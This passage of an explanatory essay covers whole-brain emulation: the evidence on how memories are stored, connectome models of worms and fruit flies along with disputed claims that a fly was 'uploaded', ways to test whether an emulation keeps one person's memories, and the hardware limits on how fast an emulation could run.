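The physical signs of a memory may also depend on the animal's age. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, report that complex boutons of this sort became less common after the same kind of training, which seems to conflict with Uytiepo's result. They had previously found that young and aged mice could form a fear memory equally well but through different synaptic changes. If the signs do vary with age, neuroscientists may not be able to compile one list that works for every brain.

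### Finding a memory without a label

Uytiepo and colleagues knew which cells to examine, because they had labelled them while the mice were learning, and they knew what the mice had learned. Someone scanning Iris's brain would know neither. Even with the labels, no one could tell from the team's results whether a mouse feared one box or another.

Reading the content of a memory is much harder. Carboncopies Foundation's *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), the page for a May 2025 journal club on the mouse experiment, presents this task as a Memory Decoding Challenge, in which the goal is to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. No solution to the challenge is known.

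Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the problem with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but neuroscientists haven't agreed on whether synapses have an equivalent unit or what it would be.

An emulation might not need such a code, since builders who had copied the relevant features correctly could ask the emulation how to get into the storeroom. The failure to decode memories so far is therefore weak evidence against emulation. In practice, though, builders who can't identify a memory in a scan also can't check whether the scan captured it, and they would have to decide what to record without knowing what they could safely leave out.

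### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 from the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 12% of those invited from the list and 7% of those invited from the abstracts replied, and 230 people finished the survey. The respondents were paid.

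For some questions, respondents were asked to imagine that technicians had successfully preserved a brain with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at very low temperature.

| Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
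| Could someone in principle read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that the preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median 41%, with peaks near 10% and 75% |
| How likely is it that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, using recordings only from other members of the species? | Median 40% |
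| How likely would this be with recordings from the same animal? | Median 62% |

The first two results imply that at least a quarter of respondents agreed that memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths without agreeing that anyone could read a memory from a snapshot. They may have thought that reading a memory requires more than the structure that stores it, which would make the two answers consistent. When the survey asked what else a reader might need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, an answer externalists would sympathise with.

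The median of 41% is also misleading, because many respondents thought decoding was probably possible and many others thought it very unlikely. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% among the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference was not statistically significant.

Respondents also disagreed about how much detail a scan would need. Most thought it could ignore the individual atoms in a molecule, and most thought it would have to show structures about 500 nanometres across. A majority also thought it would need to record the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which an ordinary electron microscope scan does not provide.

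The results are a useful guide to what neuroscientists think, but some respondents called their answers "wild speculation". The low response rate is another reason for caution, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it was unlikely to attract people with a special interest in brain preservation. Two of the three authors work at organisations involved in brain preservation.

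A second survey, by McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, covered people much more committed to the idea. These people work in biostasis, the preservation of humans in the hope of reviving them later. The researchers invited 46 people, found mainly through personal networks and a conference, and 22 replied. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that memories consist primarily of connections and synaptic strengths.

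Most of these practitioners also said that if enough samples of a preserved brain had traceable connections, they would be at least 95% confident that it retained most long-term memories. Four said that no indirect measurement of this kind could convince them. One respondent wanted experiments showing that preserving connections correlates with preserving memories in mammals, which seems a reasonable requirement for 95% confidence. Many of the authors work for biostasis organisations, and they acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

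### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't specify how a brain will behave. A synapse's effect on the next cell depends on which chemical it releases and which receptor proteins the next cell uses to detect it. Electron microscope images miss most of this, and a synapse's size is only a rough guide to its strength. The images also can't show how many ion channels of each type a neuron has in its membrane, and these channels determine how easily it fires.

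Zanichelli and colleagues describe a partial remedy called expansion microscopy. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which pulls the tissue's parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish individual synapses. They can then use fluorescent labels to identify particular proteins. The method could provide a wiring map and some of the missing chemistry from the same tissue.

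Some signals don't travel through synapses. Neuromodulators such as neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton published a test of how much this matters in the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists had known for decades. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time and recorded how the other neurons in the worm's head responded, testing more than 23,000 pairs of neurons.

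The responses differed from what the wiring predicted. Some neurons influenced others they were not directly connected to, sometimes within a second. In mutant worms that had trouble releasing neuropeptides, some of these signals disappeared. The measured map of influences also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

That result suggests that wiring alone isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out working from dead tissue. Many of the unexpected signals ran between cells that make a neuropeptide and cells that have a receptor for it, so a scan that identified both molecules could help predict where such signals go.

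Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem mathematically, using an artificial neural network, the teacher, to represent a brain whose connectome is known. They then trained other networks, the students, to reproduce what the teacher did. The students had exactly the same connections as the teacher but had to learn the properties of their individual units. Their internal activity was often quite different from the teacher's. When the researchers also trained them to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's units, the activity of the other units tended to match too.

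So recordings from a few of Iris's neurons while she was alive might reveal much more about the others than one would expect from so few. This fits the survey, in which recordings from the same animal raised the median estimate for emulation from 40% to 62%. Being able to record only some neurons would help greatly with humans, since nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain. But the artificial networks were far simpler than a brain, and nobody knows how many recordings would be enough for a person.

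Real brains show some relation between wiring and function. In 2025, MICrONS, a large research consortium, published data from a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to be connected. This is a tendency across many neurons, so it reveals little about any particular synapse in Iris's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues regard inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

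### How the brain changes

Molecular detail and recordings would mainly help to model how neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds or seconds, for which physiologists have well-tested equations. To learn, an emulation also needs rules for how experience changes it. A burst of activity can alter a synapse for a few seconds, while lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. Over days or weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on more complicated chemistry, and researchers understand them less well.

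Update rules are particularly hard to measure by scanning. To find out how an hour of learning alters a synapse, a researcher would ideally image the same synapse before and after, but electron microscopy requires slicing the brain, so it can image the synapse only once. Light microscopes can follow dendritic spines in a living mouse, but only near the surface of the brain and in less detail. Neurons in a dish are easier to observe repeatedly, but they may receive patterns of stimulation nothing like those in a brain.

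Uytiepo and colleagues got around this problem by comparing labelled cells with unlabelled ones in the same tissue. As they acknowledge, their method shows an average difference after a week, but not whether the changes happened in an hour or built up over several days. Researchers could instead grow many similar neurons, stimulate them all in the same way, and destroy some at each stage to examine their molecules. Each neuron would provide one data point, and nobody knows how many points researchers would need to cover the relevant cell types, starting conditions and chemical surroundings.

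The code 4719 has to come from Iris's own brain, but the rule her brain would use to learn a new one may be much the same in other people. If so, researchers could work out most of the learning rules once and use them in every emulation. They would still have to allow for genetic differences, hormones, drugs and sleep, all of which affect learning. Small errors could gradually change an emulation's personality.

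A model with fixed synapses avoids the problem by not learning. If its moment-to-moment dynamics were accurate, it might still recall the code, and could do so a thousand times without altering the stored memory. In a living brain, recalling a memory can make it vulnerable to disruption again for a while, and the MIT researchers produced amnesia in one experiment by interfering at that stage. Fixed synapses might therefore be an advantage in a brief interview about the past, but not in work that lasted longer than a conversation.

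### How much information there is

The brain's 86 billion neurons have about 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 each. A simple way to store the wiring is to list which neuron each outgoing synapse reaches, grouped by the neuron it comes from. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, because 36 bits can distinguish only about 69 billion.

The table adds one byte (8 bits) for the strength of each synapse and 1,000 bytes for the type and properties of each neuron. Both figures are rough assumptions. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

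| Information | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Target of each synapse | 170 trillion × 37 bits | 786 TB |
| Strength of each synapse | 170 trillion × 1 byte | 170 TB |
| Properties of each neuron | 86 billion × 1,000 bytes | 86 TB |
| Total | 786 + 170 + 86 | 1,042 TB |

The total is about one petabyte. More efficient encoding could reduce this, since neurons connect mostly to others nearby and a short-range address needs fewer bits. But if an emulation also needed the amounts of 100 different proteins at every synapse, storing them at one byte each would add 17 petabytes.

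The raw images would be far larger than either. A 1.2-litre brain contains 1.2 × 10^21 cubes 10 nanometres on a side. At one byte per cube, the images would take up over a million times as much storage as the one-petabyte description. Software would have to extract the description without discarding whatever holds the memories.

The human genome is too small to specify each synapse individually. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, about a millionth of the information in the list of synaptic targets. Experience must supply some of the rest, but so does chance, and much of the petabyte may record random variation in growth that makes no difference to what Iris knows.

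Brains may also tolerate some missing data. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to lines at the same angles as before. A fact Iris had learned only once might be less robust. Specifying one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes takes just over 13 bits, but nobody knows how many synapses her brain uses to store them.

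## What existing emulations show and how understanding could be tested

Nobody has tried to retrieve a fact such as a storeroom code from an emulation, because the animals that researchers can model don't know such facts. The best-developed models are of a worm and a fruit fly. Both animals can learn, so a researcher could in principle train one, scan it, and check whether the resulting model shows the learned behavior. No published model of either animal has passed such a test.

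### A worm with 136 neurons

BAAIWorm, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, covers 136 of the roughly 300 neurons in *C. elegans*, chosen because earlier studies had linked them to sensing and movement. Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), a repost of part of the research paper, describes how the team built it. They used data on the neurons' shapes, ion channels and connections to model each neuron in detail, then joined the models into a network. The network had the right structure but not realistic activity, so they adjusted it to make its activity more realistic. In a simulated body, the finished network zigzagged towards a target as a real worm does.

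Detailed neurons and a wiring diagram did not produce realistic activity by themselves, even in one of the simplest nervous systems known. Tuning the network to resemble real activity solved the problem, but it also makes the resemblance less impressive. The model also combines data from many separate studies of worms, so it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

### What "91% accurate" means

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Its simple neurons gradually leak charge and fire when they reach a threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which was the only value the team set freely. The other values came from earlier measurements, the connectome, and software that predicts which chemical each neuron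 releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With strong enough stimulation, activity reached MN9 in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only one run out of 100. The result depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size.

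Shiu and colleagues then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. Most of the predictions came from one screen of 106 neuron types. For each type, the model predicted whether switching it on would activate MN9, and the researchers used light to switch on the same cells in real flies and watched the proboscis.

The model predicted that 11 of the 106 neuron types in the screen would move the proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. It was therefore right about 101 types, or 95%. But most types don't move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right on 84% of its 58 predictions outside the screen.

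The 91% is a score on a set of predictions about feeding and grooming circuits, not the share of a fly's behaviour that the model reproduces. A better reason to take the model seriously is that it correctly predicted something new. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. Tests in living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

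The model can't reproduce some effects of inhibition, because every neuron in it is silent until something excites it. In a living fly, a neuron called Phantom can trigger feeding, perhaps by inhibiting a second neuron that normally holds the feeding circuit back. In the model, the second neuron isn't already firing, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, electrical junctions between cells, long-range neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger, and its synapses never change.

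### Different answers from the same wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the pathways that flies use to see motion. They knew from the connectome which neurons connect, but not how quickly each type responds or how strong a single synapse is, which left 734 unknown values. They set these with deep learning, training the network to track movement in video clips without fitting it to any recordings from flies.

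The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the best ten with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a scene gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across these ten versions was right for all 32 cell types with a known preference. Networks with random, untrained values also did well on this test, so the wiring accounts for much of the accuracy, but they did poorly at predicting which neurons respond to movement in a particular direction.

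Even with the same wiring and training on the same task, the versions differed in how one type of cell, called T4c, responded to movement. In some versions it preferred upward movement, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward movement or had no preference. The versions with the correct preference performed best on average, but their error was less than half a percent lower than that of the versions that preferred downward movement. It would have been hard to tell which network worked like a fly by measuring only how well each one tracked motion.

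The wiring in this model isn't a copy of any one fly's. Lappalainen and colleagues combined partial maps from two datasets into one local pattern and repeated it 721 times across the visual field. If what one of those flies had seen had changed its wiring, this procedure would have removed the change.

### The fly that could already walk

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Andregg (2026), who runs the company, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, but did not say how the accuracy was measured. The figure matches the overall score of the 2024 brain model, whose first author, Philip Shiu, is Eon's head of engineering.

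An earlier announcement, reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, credited the 2024 model with 95% accuracy at predicting motor behaviour, the same as its score on the 106 types of neuron. Futurism repeated the 95% without explaining what it measured. Neither number appears to measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the software reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". A separate controller, already trained to imitate fly movements,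 converts these commands into leg movements. The fly's movement changes its sensory input, and the loop repeats.

Eon's engineers used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They also connected the Lappalainen model as a visual system, but describe its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

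Almost all the skill in the movements therefore came from the body controller, while the brain model influenced which movement the simulated fly made and when. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of these neurons. It argues that Eon could have produced much the same video with a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk.

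Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's stabilising routines could turn even badly timed signals into a convincing step. The virtual world may also have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible action at any moment. These are good objections to treating the video as evidence of an upload, but they don't undermine the correct predictions Shiu's brain model had already made, which a three-line script could not have produced.

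Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to translate between the two. The simulated body walked like a real fly's, even though the network was modelled on a worm.

According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, thinks any random network might have produced a walking fly if Eon had connected it in the same way. The article says Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas the company's own account describes imitation-trained controllers and hand-set connections. Either way, the fly's ability to walk didn't come from its connectome. Shiu told the magazine that the result was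 "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's private advisers, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave the fly's connectome a larger role by using its structure as the controller for a simulated body. They also relied on reinforcement learning, so the sphinx is a reason for caution here too. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped a fly's brain and nerve cord together. The map, published in *Nature* in June, includes connections to the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control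 fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. It could help engineers replace some of Eon's hand-set connections with real ones, though it isn't a running model.

| Model | Neurons | How the team set unknown values | Important omissions | Whose wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 of about 300 | Tuning to fit realistic activity | More than half the neurons; learning | No single worm's |
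| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | One free constant | Learning; hunger and other internal states; neuropeptides | One female fly's |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 45,669, for seeing motion | Training on a motion task | Learning after training; neuromodulators; electrical junctions | A composite |
| Eon Systems | The two fly models combined | Hand-set links to a trained body controller | Same as Shiu and colleagues; the nerve cord | A mixture |

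### What the scanned fly knew

Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press) that no existing model has all the components he thinks an emulation needs, including wiring that changes with experience. Real flies learn, remember and even have individual "personalities".

Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories. It might still have some old ones, since Shiu's model uses the wiring of one particular fly, and some of that wiring may reflect what she had learned. But that fly was dead, so Shiu and colleagues tested the model on other flies. Their experiments show that the model resembles fruit flies in general in certain ways, which was their aim, but more experiments of this kind couldn't reveal a memory that only one fly had.

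### Predicting activity and interfering with it

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to interference, as well as predictions of brain activity. Predicting activity is still the easiest test. Researchers could record an animal's brain before scanning it, fit the model to part of the recording, and check its predictions against the rest. Standard benchmarks for this kind of prediction already exist.

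A high score would be encouraging, but a purely statistical model might get one too. Neural activity often changes little from one moment to the next, so over short intervals a model could do well just by predicting no change.

Interfering with a brain reveals more about its wiring than recording its normal activity does. Suppose neuron A always fires first, then B, then C. A might excite B, which then excites C, or A might excite both, with its signal taking longer to reach C. A recording of normal activity would look the same in both cases, but silencing B would stop C from firing only in the first. An emulation with the wrong wiring could therefore predict normal activity perfectly but wrongly predict the effect of silencing B.

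A researcher can see every possible cause in a network of only three neurons, but in a real brain, a neuron that nobody is recording might drive all three. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a way to reliably estimate one neuron's influence on another even when there are hidden causes like this. An "effectome" is a map of these influences rather than of physical connections.

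Shiu's model has passed a limited test of this kind, since many of its predictions were about the effects of switching a neuron on or off. A harder test would interfere with many neurons at once, in untried combinations. The Carboncopies Foundation would also check whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, meaning a pattern of activity that tracks which way the fly is facing. It would require the activity to match even when the fly isn't performing a task.

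### A habit that only one fly had

A model of a typical fly could pass all of these tests. To find out whether an individual's memory has survived, researchers would have to teach different flies different things.

Suppose researchers train ten flies with two smells, tossing a coin for each fly to decide which smell comes with an electric shock. After training, each fly avoids the smell that came with the shock. Technicians who don't know how the coins landed then scan all ten brains, build an emulation from each scan, and expose each emulation to both smells. The chance that all ten would avoid the right smell by luck is one in 1,024. A general dislike of one smell couldn't explain that result, because all ten emulations would then avoid the same smell, and the coin almost certainly didn't land the same way every time.

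Shiu's model would probably fail the test. Flies store this sort of memory largely by weakening synapses in a brain region called the mushroom body. The model sets the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, so a weakened synapse counts as much as a strong one. For the model to pass, its builders would have to find some visible or chemical sign of the weakening. They could reduce the cost by scanning only the mushroom body of each fly and using a standard map for the rest of the brain.

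An emulation could pass this test, which mainly checks the scan, without being able to learn anything new. To test the update rules, researchers could start pairing the other smell with a simulated shock and see whether the emulation changed its preference as quickly as a living fly would.

### Asking Iris

People can answer questions, which allows much better tests. Before her scan, Iris could write down 20 facts that appear in no record and that she has never told anyone, and seal them in an envelope. One might be the storeroom code, which an emulation would have only a one in 10,000 chance of guessing.

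The testers should also ask about things that never happened. If the emulation described a childhood trip to Norway that Iris neither took nor believed she had taken, it would look less like her. Ideally, they would compare its answers with what Iris believed, not with the truth. If the code was 4719 but she had always misremembered it as 4791, a faithful emulation would type 4791 and fail to open the lock. That mistake would be particularly good evidence, because nobody could have copied it from the lock.

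Recalling a fact is not the same as understanding it. Suppose Iris keeps a spare key in a blue teapot. Last week she gave the teapot to her sister, and she hasn't yet realized that the key went with it. The testers ask her emulation where the key is. If it says, "Oh no, it's at my sister's," and asks to borrow a phone, it has combined two of Iris's private memories to reach a conclusion she never reached, and acted on it. Functionalists think a person who understands would do the same.

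A system that was not an emulation might also pass this test. If neuroscientists learned to read memories from a scan, someone could translate Iris's into sentences and give them to a large language model, which could easily work out where the key was. To detect this, testers would have to examine the system's internal workings as well as its answers. In an emulation, disrupting the simulated cells that store the memory of the teapot should prevent it from working out where the key was, just as disrupting the real cells would prevent Iris from doing so.

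The longest test would check whether the emulation stayed like Iris over several months. One with fixed synapses would fail by the second morning, when it greeted the same tester as a stranger, but slightly inaccurate learning rules might take weeks to show. It would be hard to say how much change was too much, because people change too and the scan would leave no living Iris for comparison, since it destroys the brain. Researchers would need to know how much people like her normally change over the same period.

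### Copies made from behaviour

A much cheaper way to imitate Iris would be to interview her. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave each transcript to a large language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The resulting agents matched people's answers on the General Social Survey about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own answers about 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first number by the second and reported that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers.

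This is a sensible way to adjust for people's inconsistency, and it would also be useful for judging emulations. But it doesn't mean the agents gave the right answer 85% of the time. Also, the survey asks about attitudes and habits, such as political views, that an interviewer can learn a lot about in two hours.

Later work has been less encouraging about new situations. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins" built from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. They ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The twins also varied less than the people did. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture some differences between people, but did not make them much better at predicting exactly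 what a particular person would say.

Newer language models might do better, and a longer interview would help. But like the model trained on a diary, an interview-based copy of Iris could not supply the storeroom code unless the code could be inferred from its data. Such copies are therefore a useful comparison for an emulation. If a language model given her interviews does as well on a test as the emulation, the test does not measure anything that requires a scan.

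### What the tests could not settle

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that could pass any typed conversation test of limited length without thinking. For an hour-long test, its programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into the hour. When the tester types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the only intelligence involved is the programmers'. If he is right, whether a machine understands depends on how it produces its answers, not just on what they are.

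Nobody could build this machine. If a tester could choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would need to prepare for 10^90 conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So when a real machine answers a long series of unexpected questions well, it must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. Block is right that behaviour doesn't prove understanding, but it is still evidence of it.

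Testers could also rule out a lookup table by inspecting the machine's internals, because a lookup table contains no state that stands for the teapot and affects both what the machine says about tea and where it looks for a key. Carboncopies Foundation argues that without inspecting the internal circuits, nobody can distinguish an emulation from a lookup table or a simple script.

An emulation of Iris that passed every test, including the internal ones, would convince most functionalists that it understands. It would not convince Searle, who denied that a simulation would understand even if it copied every neuron firing correctly. Some externalists think the emulation's history also matters, and no test of its present abilities could reveal that history.

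The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests for consciousness, which matter here if understanding requires consciousness. She developed one, the AI Consciousness Test, with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. It tests whether a machine can easily grasp ideas such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving the death of its body. The machine must not have learned about consciousness from people, or it could just be repeating what they say. That condition makes the test almost useless for a human emulation. Iris has heard people talk about souls, dreams and ghosts all her life, and an emulation without those memories would not be a faithful copy of her.

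Schneider's other proposal, the chip test, resembles the experiment in which surgeons gradually replaced Anna's neurons. Surgeons would put chips into parts of a living person's brain that support consciousness and ask whether any experience had gone missing. If the person noticed she could no longer see colours, the chip would have failed. But a person with a perfect chip would always report that nothing had changed, as Anna did, so the test can only detect bad chips.

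David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel have argued that the people who most need convincing have reason to distrust the results of both tests. These people suspect that a machine could behave like a conscious person without being conscious, and the same suspicion applies to a machine that passes.

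## How fast an emulation could run and what speed would gain

If Iris's emulation ran at ten times the speed of her brain, a test that followed it through six months of its life would take about 18 days. Its *speed-up factor*, the number of seconds of brain time simulated per second of clock time, would be 10. A factor of 1 is real time, and a factor below 1 is slower than real time.

Estimates of an emulation's maximum speed range from about 5 to more than a million times that of a biological brain. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about hardware. The low figure is for chips that data centres already use, and the high one is for machines that nobody has designed.

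### The case for a million-fold speed-up

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches in an ordinary computer chip can change state billions of times a second. The economist Robin Hanson builds on this contrast in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. In the chapter *Scales*, he also compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster.

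A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, whereas the fastest circuits can switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to compute whether a neuron should fire, the emulation could still run a million times faster than the brain. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough.

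He doesn't expect most emulations to run at that speed. His typical worker is a "kilo-em", which runs 1,000 times faster than a human and would live through a year in under nine hours.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

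The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed amount to four and a half years. (Bostrom also says that such a mind could watch a falling teacup for several hours. A cup that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a little over one hour is more accurate.)

### Why switching speed misleads

All 86 billion neurons in a brain work at once, but a chip has to update its simulated neurons in turn. A moderately detailed model neuron needs about 345 arithmetic operations per update and 10,000 updates per simulated second. Simulating one second of the whole brain would therefore take about 3 × 10^17 operations, not counting the synapses.

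An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can do about 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second at reduced precision. Even if one H100 could hold all the data, it would need 38 minutes to simulate one second of neural activity, which is about 2,300 times slower than life, although its transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. To get the million-fold speed-up in Hanson's calculation, builders would have to give each neuron its own circuits, or something close to it.

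Fetching data is often harder than doing the arithmetic. A simulation might store 16 bytes for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. If the program read every synapse at every step, it would have to move 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 can read about three trillion bytes a second from its memory, so the job would take nine million chips.

Programmers can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, a typical synapse needs no update in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. A few thousand chips could handle the remaining traffic if they could read scattered pieces of memory at full speed, but they can't.

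Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and the connections between chips, not raw processing power. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. It describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained about 24 million billion operations a second, roughly 1% of the processors' theoretical maximum.

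### A tenth of a millisecond at a time

Simulators that advance in fixed steps usually update the neurons at least every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, according to *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025). To run in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps, the computer must finish each step within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). To run N times faster, it must finish each step within 100/N microseconds. In the simplest design, the chips must update their neurons and exchange spikes within that time, because the next step depends on the results.

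If an emulation ran on 20,000 H100s, each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, each step would take about 11 microseconds.

| Speed-up factor | Time available per step | Time left after updating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

At five times real time, 9 microseconds remain for the synapses and for communication. Feng and colleagues report that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across LineShine's network, so several hops would fit. At ten times real time, the computing alone takes too long.

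The 11-microsecond figure is optimistic because it assumes that the chips always work at their peak rate. If they achieved only 1% of that rate, as LineShine's processors did, the emulation would run at about a tenth of real time. A model with detailed neurons should do better than 1%, since it does more arithmetic with each piece of data it fetches, but how much better is unclear.

The limit of 10 also isn't fixed. With 200,000 chips, each would have a tenth as many neurons to update, and computing each step would take about one microsecond. Communication would then become the main obstacle. At 100 times real time, a whole step would last one microsecond, which is less time than a single hop takes on LineShine's network.

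Programmers have some ways around this too. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so the simulation often doesn't need to deliver it by the next step. In Feng and colleagues' model, messages between processors had an average of 76 steps to arrive, although the most urgent had only one. Their program sends the urgent messages immediately and the others while the processors are computing. *OACM* (2026) proposes that processors synchronise only once every several steps and go back to correct their work if necessary.

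With enough chips and clever scheduling, an emulation might therefore run well over ten times faster than a living brain. But the time allowed for each spike to arrive shrinks as the emulation speeds up. At a factor of 1,000, a spike that takes one millisecond to travel through the brain has to arrive within one microsecond, which would leave a network like LineShine's no time to spare. At a factor of a million, one network hop would take more than a second of the emulation's own time. An emulation that fast would need a machine about as compact as a brain, not one spread across a data centre.

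Longer time steps would also speed up an emulation, but they would make it less accurate. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) used steps of one millisecond in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. Over one simulated second, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with much finer steps, and the errors tended to grow with time. That was acceptable for comparing the model with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but it would be more worrying in an emulation that had to remember Iris's storeroom code the following week.

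### Memory and running cost

The design needs so many chips for their memory, not for arithmetic. A basic description of the brain might fit into one petabyte, but a running emulation that can learn must also store each synapse's recent activity and any lasting change in progress, which brings the total to perhaps 3 to 5 petabytes.

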